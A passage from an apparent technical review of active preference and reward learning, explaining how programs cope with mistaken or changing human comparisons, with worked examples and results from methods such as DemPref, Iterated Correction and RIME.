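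Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, tested a program that assumed a constant 85 per cent chance of a correct answer on simulated people who followed the logistic model instead. Each question asked the person to compare two paths, each of which was the best path for one candidate weight vector. The program looked for two candidates that were both plausible and for which choosing the wrong path would be much worse than choosing the right one.

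They compared it with the mutual-information method from *Asking Easy Questions*, which assumed the correct logistic model. Each run used ten questions per method, with 200 runs per task. The main measure was path error, the shortfall in true reward of the path planned with the learned weights.

In a driving task with four features, the two methods ended with similar path errors, although the mutual-information method had learned the weights more accurately. The constant-rate program did better when there were more features. In a harder version of the driving task, its path error was close to zero in three quarters of runs by the eighth question, while the mutual-information method still had a median error of about 0.05 after ten. In a navigation task with 19 features, the constant-rate program found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions, while the mutual-information method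 still had an average error of about 0.15 after eight.

A program with a wrong model of the person's answers can still learn well. The experiment doesn't show that a constant error rate is a better assumption, because the two programs also chose different questions, which probably explains much of the result. The program that assumes a constant rate avoids close calls, where that assumption is most misleading, and the person rarely picks the wrong path when two paths differ greatly in value. In the first driving task, the simulated person answered this program's questions correctly 94 per cent of the time on average, compared with 84 per cent for the mutual-information questions. In the other two tasks she was right 96 and 99 per cent of the time. The program's estimate of 85 per cent was too low in every task, which is safer than being too high.

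### Easy questions and the answer "about equal"

Choosing questions by mutual information reduces the number of wrong answers a program has to recover from, because it favours questions that the person can answer confidently. In the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, however, it led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions. Its advantage over volume removal therefore comes largely from avoiding the comparisons between nearly equal options that volume removal favours.

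In all three tasks where Bıyık and colleagues had the program construct its questions from scratch instead of choosing them from a fixed pool, it also learned faster with mutual information than with volume removal.

They couldn't count false answers in their user study, because nobody knows a real person's true weights. The study may also have made participants more consistent than usual, because they were asked to rank plain-language descriptions of the features before the questions began, to encourage them to apply the same priorities throughout.

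Another way to prevent false answers is to let the person say that two options are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues add this answer to the logistic model with a parameter δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive:

P(first | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − w · ψ))

P(second | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + w · ψ))

P(about equal | w) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(first | w) × P(second | w).

When δ is zero, the third answer, "about equal", never occurs and the model is the ordinary logistic one. With δ = 1, the value used in the simulations, a person who sees two identical trajectories says "about equal" 46 per cent of the time. On the question that she would otherwise answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, she answers correctly 77 per cent of the time, says "about equal" 19 per cent, and answers wrongly 4 per cent.

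False answers are rarer under this model, but each one moves the odds further in the wrong direction. The program gives a definite answer more weight because it assumes that a person with doubts would have said "about equal". In the example with A and B, a false answer now moves the odds to about 1:20 instead of 1:9. If she says "about equal", the odds don't change, because that answer was equally probable under both candidates.

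In the simulations, the extra "about equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning. To find out why, Bıyık and colleagues ran a version in which the program threw away every "about equal" answer. This slowed learning in the driving, tossing and robot arm tasks but made little difference in the abstract linear system. The slower learning in those three tasks shows that these answers carry information. They indicate that the difference in reward is small, which rules out candidates that predict a large one.

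The program can learn δ together with the weights. Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated people whose values of δ ranged from 0 to 2. Knowing δ in advance helped, but even without knowing it, the program learned faster than when people had to choose one option or the other. They suggest that the program could also learn the temperature parameter, which sets the general noise level, although it would then need to fix the length of w to separate its effect from that of the temperature.

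They also propose favouring questions in which one feature differs much more than the others, because people may find these easier to interpret. This could reduce confusion that the logistic model leaves out. However, they tested it only on simulated people, who can't be confused in this way. The real participants weren't offered the answer "about equal" either, so the evidence for that option also comes from simulations.

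### Mistakes that repeat

All these calculations assume that errors are independent. If a person presses the wrong button, the program can ask again and will probably get the right answer. But if she has misunderstood the picture, she may give the same false answer every time. After two such answers, the odds in the example are 81 to 1 against the truth, and after three they are 729 to 1.

The answer model can allow for this. Suppose the person still errs 10 per cent of the time, but half of her errors are misunderstandings that recur whenever the same question comes up. The first false answer moves the odds to 1:9 as before. A second false answer to the same question moves them to about 1:16, and a third leaves them almost unchanged, because the model allows for a lasting misunderstanding. Under this model, the program learns more by asking a different question about the same trade-off than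 by repeating the first.

Asking a different question won't help if the misunderstanding affects the whole task. If a driver takes every recorded collision for a near miss, all her answers will match those of someone who doesn't mind collisions, and the learner can't tell the two apart by asking for more comparisons of the same kind.

Features missing from the program's list have a similar effect. A person who cares about smoothness may reject the faster of two motions because it is jerky. If the program has no feature for smoothness, her answer looks like a mistake about speed, and she will repeat it each time she sees that pair. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who used features that the program lacked. The more features were missing, the less accurately the program predicted their answers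 after 30 questions, and the smaller the advantage of choosing questions actively rather than at random.

Researchers often check reliability by asking the same question twice, which reveals only errors that vary from one answer to the next. Keswani and colleagues describe a study in which people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 comparisons a day for ten days, including the same six every day. On some of these six, they departed from their own most common answer 10 to 18 per cent of the time, and they were less consistent on comparisons they found difficult. A participant who misread a patient's profile in the same way every day would have seemed perfectly reliable.

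### Preferences that change

In the kidney study, many people also appeared to weigh the patients' features differently from one day to the next. An answer that was right when the person gave it can therefore be wrong a week later. The usual belief update cannot represent this because it assumes that one fixed set of weights produced all the answers.

Suppose a person gives ten answers in favour of A and then changes her mind to B. By then the odds are about 3.5 billion to one in favour of A, and it will take ten answers for B, as many as she gave for A, just to make them even again.

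Keswani and colleagues studied this problem in simulated sessions of up to 50 questions, with 50 simulated people for each condition. Each person's preferences changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some simplified their preferences to a single feature, others went from one feature to all of them, and the rest switched to entirely new weights. The researchers compared random choice with the main active method, which chose the question with the highest mutual information.

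Active choice was always more accurate before the change. What happened afterwards depended mainly on the number of features and how late the change came:

- With five features, the active method usually regained its lead. When people kept only their most important feature after ten questions, it was ahead again within another ten. When they switched to new weights, this took up to about 20.
- With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, the active method was no better than random choice for the rest of the session, and sometimes worse.

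Keswani and colleagues attribute the poor results to the method's dependence on earlier answers. The program has asked many questions about the fine details of a preference the person no longer holds, and it keeps using those answers to choose new questions, whereas random questions don't depend on the old preference.

They also simulated two kinds of noise. In the first, the person works out how much better one option is and then makes a random error in the result. The active method kept its lead over choosing questions at random even when these errors were large. In the second, her weights vary randomly around an average from one question to the next. Here the active method had almost no advantage at any noise level.

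The difference may follow from the mathematics of the two kinds of noise. With the first, the program can get a more reliable answer by showing options that differ more. With the second, the random part of the answer is the variation in w multiplied by ψ, so doubling the difference between the options doubles both the signal and the noise, and the answer is no more reliable.

A program can allow for changing preferences by giving older answers less weight. For example, it could multiply the logarithm of the odds by 0.8 before adding each new answer. After ten answers for A and a change of mind, three answers for B would put B ahead, instead of the eleven needed without the discount. But the program could never accumulate more than five answers' worth of evidence, even about a preference that stayed the same. Keswani and colleagues suggest weighting answers by age or discarding the first few,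 but note that most such remedies require knowing in advance what kind of instability to expect.

### Choosing whom to ask

When several people can answer, the program can choose the person as well as the question. Asking the most reliable person seems the obvious choice, but Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a less reliable one is often more informative. They give each person, or teacher, a reliability parameter β in the logistic model:

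P(I | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−I β w · ψ)).

A teacher with β = 0 guesses at random, and one with a very high β almost never errs. The near-perfect teacher reveals which option is better but not by how much, because she gives the same answer whether the difference is small or large. A less reliable teacher errs more often when the difference is small, so the frequency of her mistakes indicates the size of the difference.

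Suppose that, under the program's current beliefs, the first option is certainly better and the difference in reward is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. A teacher with β = 1 chooses the first option 62 per cent of the time if the difference is 0.5 and 88 per cent if it is 2, so her answer provides 0.067 bits of information about the difference. A teacher with β = 10 chooses it more than 99 per cent of the time in both cases, so her answer provides only 0.003 bits. The more reliable teacher, with β = 10, is much more useful when either option could be better. If the difference is equally likely to be +1 or −1, her answer provides nearly a full bit, compared with 0.16 bits from the teacher with β = 1.

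Barnett and colleagues' program calculates how accurate its belief is likely to be after each teacher's answer, and asks the teacher with the best result. They tested it on simulated restaurant recommendations, where the three features were cleanliness, spiciness and suitability for vegans. They used 21 teachers, with values of β from 0 to 4, and 100 questions in each of 100 runs. The program learned more accurately than when it always asked the most reliable teacher, asked one at random, or always asked the one with β = 1. It tended to start with reliable teachers and move to less reliable ones as its belief became narrower.

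Two aspects of the experiment may exaggerate the value of unreliable teachers. First, the accuracy measures depended on the length of w as well as its direction. Error-free comparisons can never reveal the length, but the length doesn't affect the alignment score or which trajectory a planner finds best. Second, the questions were random. A program that chose its questions might learn the same trade-offs from a reliable teacher by asking about options that set one feature against another.

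The method also depends on knowing each teacher's reliability. If the program assumes that β is 4 when it is really 2, it will estimate every difference in reward at about half its true size, because the teacher makes more mistakes than the assumed β implies. With a single teacher, this would shorten w without changing its direction. With several teachers, the program may ask one mainly about cleanliness and another mainly about spiciness, and misjudging one teacher's reliability would distort the trade-off between the two.

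Barnett and colleagues assume that the values of β are known and constant. They acknowledge this as a limitation and suggest that a teacher's reliability could vary with the subject. They also assume that all teachers share the same preferences. Diners may disagree about spicy food because their tastes differ, and a program built on this assumption would treat that disagreement as error.

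## Iterated Correction, which carries the preferred behaviour into the next question

Making questions easier to answer can reduce the number of wrong answers a program receives. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, tried to do this by including in each question a behaviour that the person already likes. They called this Iterated Correction.

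The name Iterated Correction refers to correcting the trajectory, which should improve from one question to the next as the person picks better trajectories. The program never edits, discounts or repeats an earlier answer, even one that later answers contradict.

### A demonstration sets the starting belief

Iterated Correction is an optional part of DemPref, a method that learns from demonstrations as well as comparisons. A demonstration contains much more information than an answer to a comparison question but is often inaccurate, so DemPref first uses a demonstration to find roughly the right region of weights. It then narrows that region with comparison questions, whose answers are more accurate.

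The program assumes that people are more likely to demonstrate trajectories with higher rewards. Its starting belief is

p(w) ∝ exp(β_D w · Σ φ(ξ_D)),

where the sum runs over the demonstrations ξ_D, w has length at most 1, and β_D expresses how well the program expects the person to demonstrate. Palan and colleagues set β_D to 0.1, so the program treats demonstrations with caution. If a demonstration is worth 10 units more under one candidate than under another, it favours the first by a factor of only 2.7. For comparisons, they set the corresponding parameter β to 5. A person with that β picks the better of two trajectories 99.3 per cent of the time when they differ by a single unit.

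The formula simplifies the full calculation, which would also divide by a term that depends on w and covers everything else the person could have done. Without that term, the belief leans towards whatever features the demonstration has, including features that every possible trajectory shares.

Palan and colleagues first tested how much demonstrations help without Iterated Correction, using three simulated tasks: driving on a motorway (Driver), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and reaching past an obstacle with a robot arm (Fetch Reach). After one demonstration and ten questions, the program reached an alignment score that took 30 questions in Driver, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 in Fetch Reach without the demonstration.

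Extra demonstrations didn't always help. Three were better than one in Lunar Lander, and in Driver for roughly the first ten questions. In Fetch Reach, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, three were worse than one. The exponents in the formula add up, so a flaw that all three demonstrations share counts three times as evidence against the true reward, much as a repeated wrong answer would.

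### Why both options can be poor

In the second stage, DemPref constructs two trajectories from scratch, searching for the pair with the highest volume removal. The search can stop at a local peak, and in tasks with many controls it may return two trajectories far from anything the person wants. A post about DemPref by the Stanford AI Lab shows such a pair for the robot arm. Neither movement resembles the task, so the person struggles to choose in a way that fits her reward function, and her answer can mislead the program.

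Palan and colleagues blamed the search, but the score, volume removal, is also at fault because it favours pairs of identical trajectories. Iterated Correction keeps the same kind of search and score, but guarantees that at least one trajectory in the question is reasonably good.

### Storing the winner

With one demonstration, the method works as follows:

1. The program stores the demonstration.
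2. It generates two new trajectories, choosing them so that they and the stored one together have the highest volume removal.
3. The person ranks all three from best to worst.
4. The program updates its belief with the whole ranking.
5. It stores the trajectory that came first and returns to step 2.

The person could simply pick her favourite, but the program would then learn nothing about how she compares the other two. To use the whole ranking, the program needs a probability for each possible order. Palan and colleagues take this from the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best trajectory, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If ξ_(i) is the trajectory in place i, and she ranks n of them, the probability is

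P(ξ_(1), …, ξ_(n) | w) = ∏_{i=1}^{n} [ exp(β w · φ(ξ_(i))) / Σ_{j=i}^{n} exp(β w · φ(ξ_(j))) ].

With two trajectories, this is the ordinary logistic model.

Suppose β is 1, the stored trajectory S has a reward of 2, and the new trajectories X and Y have rewards of 1 and 0. The person puts S first with probability e² / (e² + e + 1) = 0.67. She then puts X ahead of Y with probability e / (e + 1) = 0.73. The probability of the correct order is the product of the two, 0.49.

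The stored trajectory makes only part of the question easier. If X and Y both had a reward of 0, she would still put S first 79 per cent of the time, but she would have to guess the order of X and Y, which is the hard comparison the method was meant to avoid. This guess does little harm under the Plackett–Luce model, because the model gives both orders of a near tie similar probabilities.

The stored trajectory also leaves the flaw in volume removal uncorrected. The program scores a set of three by the least volume that any of the six possible rankings would remove. If all three trajectories were identical, each ranking would have probability 1/6 and the score would be 5/6, the highest possible. So in theory, the best question is still the stored trajectory and two copies of it.

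If the person gives several demonstrations, the program keeps them in a buffer. For each question, it draws one at random and then replaces it in the buffer with the top-ranked trajectory.

### What a mistaken ranking does

Palan and colleagues don't discuss mistaken rankings, but the effects follow from the method's rules. A ranking changes the stored trajectory and the belief, and a mistake doesn't always damage both.

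In the example with S, X and Y, suppose the program is deciding between the true weights and a rival set of weights that gives the trajectories the opposite order, with values of 0, 1 and 2. The table shows how four of the six possible rankings would change the odds.

| Ranking | Change in the odds, truth to rival | Trajectory stored next |
|---|---|---|
| S, X, Y (correct) | 20 to 1 | S, reward 2 |
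| X, S, Y | 7.4 to 1 | X, reward 1 |
| S, Y, X | 2.7 to 1 | S, reward 2 |
| Y, X, S | 1 to 20 | Y, reward 0 |

In the second row, the person wrongly puts X first. The program stores a worse trajectory than before and gets weaker evidence than the correct ranking would have given. Its belief still moves towards the truth, because she correctly puts S above Y. In the third row, her mistake weakens the evidence, but the program still stores the right trajectory. In the last row, the program stores the worst of the three trajectories and its belief moves towards the rival.

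Once X has replaced S, the program has no copy of S, so it must generate a trajectory better than X, and the person must rank that trajectory first. Until then, each question contains a less attractive option than it could have. This may make the questions harder to answer, but it adds no false evidence, because the program learns only from the rankings and not from which trajectory is stored.

The false ranking remains in the belief as one factor among many even after a better trajectory replaces X. As with any other false answer, only later correct answers can outweigh it.

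With a buffer, a mistake spoils only one of the stored trajectories. But if the buffer holds three, the spoiled one appears in only a third of the questions, so it takes longer to replace. A program could reduce the damage by keeping all past winners and showing the one with the highest expected reward under the current belief. A single mistake would then matter less, because the belief is based on every answer.

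How often the wrong trajectory wins depends on β. In the example, it wins 33 per cent of the time if β is 1, but less than 1 per cent of the time if β is 5.

### The test in simulation

Palan and colleagues tested Iterated Correction in Driver and Lunar Lander. Each run used one demonstration and 25 questions, and each condition had eight runs. They generated 100 demonstrations and used the best and the worst by alignment score. The table shows how many questions the program needed without Iterated Correction to match its score after ten questions with it.

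| Task | Demonstration | Questions needed without Iterated Correction | Was the improvement significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Good | about 20 | Yes |
| Driver | Poor | far more than 25 | Yes |
| Lunar Lander | Good | about 15 | No |
| Lunar Lander | Poor | about 20 | Yes |

Iterated Correction helped more when the demonstration was poor. Palan and colleagues attribute this to volume removal, which favours trajectories that differ from one another. If the demonstration is already good, any better trajectory probably resembles it, so the program is unlikely to generate one.

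It is less certain that storing the winner caused the improvement. A ranking of three has six possible outcomes, so it can carry up to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, while a choice between two carries at most 1 bit. If the comparison program used pairs, ten rankings could have provided as much information as about 26 choices. The comparison program caught up within about 20 questions in three of the four settings, so the extra information per answer could explain the whole difference.

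The comparison program probably asked about pairs of trajectories. Palan and colleagues call it the standard method, which they describe as showing two trajectories, and the Stanford AI Lab's post contrasts the three options of Iterated Correction with the usual two. But neither the paper nor its appendix states how many trajectories the program showed in this test, and the appendix refers readers to the code for further details.

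In another of their experiments, on the same two tasks but without demonstrations or stored trajectories, the program learned significantly faster when the simulated person ranked all the options than when she only picked the best. This held with both three and five options. Ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five, which fits the limits of 2.6 and 2.3 bits per answer.

The gain was larger with poor demonstrations, which is some evidence that the stored trajectory helps, since the extra bits were available with good demonstrations too. But a poor demonstration also leaves the program with more to learn, so richer answers might help more there. A cleaner test would have both programs ask for rankings of three, with only one of them keeping the winner.

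The results also come from a narrow set of simulated people. Palan and colleagues chose one set of true weights by hand for each task, so all eight runs in a task used the same preferences. Planning software that was given those weights produced the demonstrations. Later tests of question selection typically used 100 randomly drawn reward functions.

### Fifteen people and a real robot arm

Palan and colleagues also ran a study with 15 people and a real Fetch robot arm, but left out Iterated Correction. Each person taught the arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. With one system they gave five demonstrations by keyboard, and with the other, DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparison questions. Palan and colleagues chose these numbers so that a simulated person would get about equally accurate weights from both.

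The robot then learned to perform the task from each reward function, and the participants watched it in a slightly different layout. They significantly preferred the result from DemPref and would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). After learning from demonstrations alone, the robot often didn't reach for the target. In several cases it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which stood closer to the arm in one of the new layouts.

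However, people didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use, although many had struggled with the keyboard controls. Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question, or about 11 minutes over 15 questions. One found it hard to tell what they were being asked in the comparisons.

Iterated Correction might have reduced the total wait by requiring fewer questions. It may not have shortened the wait for each question, because the program still has to construct two new trajectories. The person would also have had to rank three movements instead of choosing between two, and the study doesn't show how reliably people can do that.

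Choosing questions in batches is the usual way to reduce waiting, but it is awkward to combine with Iterated Correction, because each question includes the previous question's winner. All the questions in a batch could share one stored trajectory, or each could use a different one from the buffer. With a shared trajectory, the batch might produce several winners that the person has never compared with each other, and the program would need a rule for choosing among them.

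### A smaller role in the 2021 version

*Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) develops DemPref further and replaces volume removal with mutual information, which addresses the cause of uninformative questions. The article mentions Iterated Correction only in a short list of possible extensions, alongside batch selection, and doesn't test it again. Both methods can work with mutual information, since they only require a program that maintains a belief and chooses questions greedily.

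It does add an argument for asking for demonstrations first. A demonstration provides the same information whenever the person gives it, but a program that already has one can choose better questions. Bıyık and colleagues present as a theorem that demonstrations followed by questions yield at least as much information as the reverse order. The argument is sound for a single question. For a series, it assumes that greedy choices made after the demonstration provide at least as much total information as those made before it, which greedy selection doesn't guarantee.

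The simulations support the conclusion, though the effect is small. In four tasks with 100 random reward functions each, giving one demonstration before 15 questions led to consistently higher alignment scores than giving the same demonstration after them. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more than its timing, especially in the first few questions. These demonstrations were the best trajectories in a large pool, so they contained none of the errors people make when they steer a robot.

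### Improving a trajectory by talking about it

Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, also improve a trajectory step by step, but the person describes the improvement in words. She watches one trajectory and says, for example, "move farther from the stove". Her feedback identifies the feature she wants to change, whereas a comparison shows only which of two trajectories she prefers.

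To interpret such remarks, the program represents trajectories and phrases as vectors in the same space. It learns this space from pairs of trajectories, each with a phrase that describes how the second differs from the first. Training adjusts the vectors so that v · (e_B − e_A) is large and positive, where v is the phrase's vector and e_A and e_B are the vectors of the first and second trajectories. After each remark, the program searches a fixed set for the trajectory whose difference from the current one best matches the phrase, and shows it next.

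In two simulated tasks, lifting a cube and pressing a button, this improved the trajectory over 15 rounds but didn't reach the best one available. Hirota and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a lack of memory. Each step uses only the latest remark, so the program can cycle between good trajectories. For example, "move faster" might lead it to a trajectory that passes too close to the stove, and "move farther from the stove" might lead it back to the slow one.

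Iterated Correction avoids this loop in two ways. The current trajectory is always among the options, so a person who ranks correctly never replaces it with a worse one. The program also keeps a belief based on all her earlier rankings.

Hirota and colleagues' solution is to learn a reward function from the entire history of remarks. The program adds the phrase's vector to the trajectory's vector to get an imaginary improved trajectory, and treats the remark as a comparison in which the person preferred the improved trajectory to the original. It also infers that she cares more about the change she asked for than about others she could have mentioned.

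Remarks bring a new source of mistakes, because a program can misread one and learn from a false answer even though the person said what she meant. When Hirota and colleagues tested the trained vectors on new phrases and trajectories, the vectors matched the direction of the difference 85 per cent of the time in one task and 83 per cent in the other.

Ten people took part in a study comparing remarks with ordinary comparisons, in which they taught a robot arm to pick up a spoon in a toy kitchen without hitting a pan. Each person gave 20 remarks and answered 20 comparison questions. Half started with remarks and half with comparisons. Giving a remark took 11.3 per cent less time than answering a comparison question, even though people had to type it, because they watched one trajectory instead of two. They also gave higher ratings to the behaviour the robot learned from remarks. Still, eight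 of the ten found comparisons convenient, while only six found remarks convenient.

In a separate study of ten people, choosing trajectories by mutual information instead of at random improved the ratings slightly, but the difference wasn't significant. Each person saw 20 of only 32 available trajectories, so the two methods must have shown many of the same ones.

### Corrections by hand

In robotics, "correction" can also mean a physical correction, in which a person pushes the robot's arm or otherwise changes its movement directly. She creates the better trajectory herself, whereas in Iterated Correction the program creates the options and she ranks them. Palan and colleagues acknowledge a similar inspiration from earlier work, in which a person repeatedly made small improvements to a trajectory the system proposed.

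Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, describe a robot carrying a cup of coffee. The person pushes the arm away from her laptop, which changes the planned trajectory ξ to a corrected one, ξ_h. The standard method assumes only that ξ_h is better than ξ, not that it is the best possible, and updates the estimated weights by

ŵ_new = ŵ + α [φ(ξ_h) − φ(ξ)],

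where α sets the size of the step. The term in brackets is the feature difference ψ for a comparison that the corrected trajectory won.

A push can easily change more than the person intended. If she moves the cup 0.3 units farther from the laptop and it also ends up 0.2 units farther from a nearby table, the program raises the weights for both distances and may then avoid the table for no reason. Losey and O'Malley replace α with a matrix from a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity from noisy measurements. The filter can represent low uncertainty about the laptop's weight and high uncertainty about the table's. The program can then choose a new starting position or layout in which the next correction should reduce the uncertainty about the table. The filter also allows the weights to drift between corrections, so older corrections gradually lose influence.

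*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) turns physical corrections back into comparisons, using 876 corrections from 120 people. Each correction provides a comparison between the corrected path and the one the robot would have followed. The correction's timing provides others, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour was getting worse just before the person stepped in. Comparisons based on the corrected path were particularly good for inferring what the person wanted the robot to do, while those based on timing were better for predicting when someone would intervene. Using both kinds worked well for both purposes, including for people whose corrections weren't in the training data.

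This approach gets many comparisons from one intervention, which also multiplies the effect of a mistake. In one version, the program matches the corrected path with the original at 30 points and counts each point as a separate comparison. If the person pushes the arm the wrong way, the program may receive up to 30 false answers at once and treat them as independent.

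## Finding, flipping and re-asking suspect answers

Some programs try to identify false answers and then ignore them, reverse them or send them back to a person. This matters most when the reward model is a neural network, because such a network tends to learn the general pattern in the answers first but also fits the false ones with enough training.

### What simulated mistakes do to a learner

Most of this work concerns preference-based reinforcement learning. A robot learns by trial and error to earn reward from a reward model, while the program asks someone to compare short recordings of its attempts. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for such learners with five kinds of imperfect simulated person:

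- One gives the opposite of the true answer 10 per cent of the time, at random.
- One follows the logistic answer model, so she errs mostly on close calls.
- One is short-sighted and gives more weight to the end of each recording.
- One answers "about equal" when the rewards are similar.
- One skips the question when neither recording shows much of the desired behaviour.

In tests, the learners PEBBLE and PrefPPO both coped fairly well with "about equal" answers and skipped questions. In a difficult task with a four-legged robot, these even helped more than perfect answers did. Both learners often did poorly when the person gave wrong answers, either at random or on close calls.

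*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports how PEBBLE performed with 10 per cent of answers reversed at random. The four-legged robot (Quadruped) earned a total reward of 292, compared with 620 without errors. A two-legged robot (Walker) earned 749 instead of 877, and a robot arm's success rate at pressing a button fell only from 100 to 93 per cent. The comparison is rough because the error-free figures come from a separate test, and Cheng and colleagues don't say how many answers it used.

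A simple precaution is to soften every answer, for example by training the model to give the chosen option a probability of 0.95 instead of 1. Lee and colleagues found that this gave only marginal gains. Softening weakens correct answers as much as mistaken ones, so a program that could tell them apart should do better.

*B-Pref* also gives some reason to doubt that varied batches help. In the Quadruped task, choosing questions that were far apart worked no better than choosing at random, while choosing questions on which an ensemble's predictions disagreed worked better than both. Lee and colleagues measured distance between the raw recordings, which may be a poor measure of how much two questions overlap. They also tried making the batches larger or smaller during training, and saw no big gain in most tasks.

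### When flipping helps

Suppose a person gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a detector flags the suspicious ones. The program can drop the flagged answers or flip them, so that "first" becomes "second". The table compares two detectors.

| False answers caught | True answers wrongly flagged | False answers left after flipping | False answers left after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (16 of 20) | 10% (8 of 80) | 12 of 100 | 4 of 76 |
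| 50% (10 of 20) | 20% (16 of 80) | 26 of 100 | 10 of 74 |

The first detector misses four false answers, and flipping makes eight true ones false, which leaves 12 false answers. The second misses ten, and flipping makes 16 true ones false, which leaves 26, more than the program had at the start.

In general, let e be the share of answers that are false, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of true answers that it wrongly flags. Flipping reduces the number of false answers only if

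e × d > (1 − e) × f.

This means more than half of the flagged answers must be false. If 20 per cent of all answers are false, d must be more than four times f. The ratio of d to f is 8 for the first detector and 2.5 for the second.

The more reliable the person, the harder this condition is to meet. If only ten of the 100 answers were false, d would have to be more than nine times f. The first detector would then miss two false answers and wrongly flag nine true ones, so flipping would leave 11 false answers instead of ten.

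Dropping suspect answers is safer than flipping them. It lowers the proportion of false answers whenever d is greater than f, as it is for both detectors, but it also discards true answers that the person took time to give. A cautious approach is therefore to flip only the answers that are almost certainly false and drop the doubtful ones.

### How RIME sorts answers

RIME, a method built on PEBBLE, works in this way. It uses the reward model, which predicts the probability of each answer, to detect suspect answers. The program uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far an answer departs from the prediction. For a definite answer, this is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. The divergence is 0.69 when p is 50 per cent, 2.3 when p is 10 per cent, and 6.9 when p is 0.1 per cent.

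The lower threshold decides which answers to trust. Cheng and colleagues derive it by supposing that −ln p is never more than some number L for a true answer. The model then gives every true answer a probability of at least e^(−L), where e is now the base of natural logarithms, so it gives the false answer to the same question at most 1 − e^(−L). The divergence for a false answer is therefore at least

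−ln(1 − e^(−L)) ≈ −ln L + L/2.

For example, if L is 0.2, the model assigns a probability of at least 82 per cent to every true answer and at most 18 per cent to every false one. The divergence is then at most 0.2 for true answers and at least 1.71 for false ones, so any threshold between these two values separates them perfectly.

The program can't calculate L exactly because it has no list of true answers. It uses the largest divergence among the answers it kept at the last update, after any flips, and adds a margin:

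lower threshold = −ln L + L/2 + b × s,

where s is the standard deviation of the divergences and b falls from 3 to 1 during training. The margin is there because the robot keeps trying new behaviour, and the model may predict badly on unfamiliar recordings even when the person answers correctly.

At each update, the program sorts all the answers so far into three groups:

- It trusts an answer if the divergence is below the lower threshold.
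- It flips an answer if the divergence is above 3 ln 10 ≈ 6.9, which means that the model gave it a probability of less than one in a thousand.
- It leaves out everything in between.

The program keeps the original answers, so one that it flips or leaves out can return at a later update.

In two tests with 30 per cent false answers, the lower threshold settled at 0.97 for Walker and 0.71 for the button task. At those thresholds, the program accepted answers to which the model assigned a probability of at least 38 per cent in Walker and 49 per cent in the button task. In the button task, it effectively learned only from answers that matched the model's predictions.

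Sorting works badly if the model starts with random predictions, so Cheng and colleagues add a warm start. Before asking any questions, PEBBLE lets the robot explore and rewards it for reaching unfamiliar states. RIME trains the reward model to predict this exploration reward, then keeps using that model in the main phase. The exploration reward contains no information about what the person wants, but the warm start also keeps the robot from losing much of what it learned while exploring.

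The two parts depend on each other. In the Walker task with 30 per cent false answers, the robot earned 431 with neither, 457 with the thresholds alone, 483 with the warm start alone and 741 with both.

It is less certain how much flipping helps. In the button task at the same error rate, the success rate was 80 per cent with flipping and 51 per cent without, but each figure is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of nearly 30 points. A large effect would be surprising, because the model already assigns the reversed answer a probability of more than 99.9 per cent, so flipping barely changes the model at first.

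### Results at different error rates

Cheng and colleagues tested both learners with random false answers. Each figure in the table is an average over five runs. The figures are total reward for the first two tasks and the percentage of successful attempts for the last two.

| Task | Number of answers | Learner | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
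| Walker | 500 | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button press | 10,000 | PEBBLE | 93 | 22 | 18 |
| Button press | 10,000 | RIME | 99.9 | 92 | 39 |
| Hammer | 20,000 | PEBBLE | 37 | 20 | 16 |
| Hammer | 20,000 | RIME | 47 | 41 | 2 |

RIME was clearly better at 20 per cent. At 30 per cent it lost its advantage in Quadruped and did worse than PEBBLE at hammering, although results there varied widely between runs.

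More answers can make up for some of this. With twice as many answers, 30 per cent of them false, RIME reached 741 in Walker, 301 in Quadruped and 80 per cent in the button task, while PEBBLE reached 431, 165 and 22 per cent. Beyond a certain error rate, extra answers help much less. With 45 per cent of answers false, RIME reached 164 in Walker from 1,000 answers and only 313 from 10,000.

A simpler rule did almost as well in some tasks. It drops a growing share of the answers that fit the model worst, up to a fixed limit. With 30 per cent false answers, it matched RIME in Quadruped and came close in the button task (74 per cent compared with 80), but was further behind in Walker and hammering. The limit was also 30 per cent, equal to the true error rate, which a designer wouldn't normally know.

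Cheng and colleagues also asked five students without a robotics background to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Each student answered 100 questions per learner, without knowing which learner each question came from. Nearly 40 per cent of their answers contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. The robot still learned to do consecutive backflips with RIME, which did significantly better than PEBBLE. Some of the contradictory answers may not have been mistakes, because the students may have had a different idea of a good backflip from the experts.

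### Why early mistakes can last

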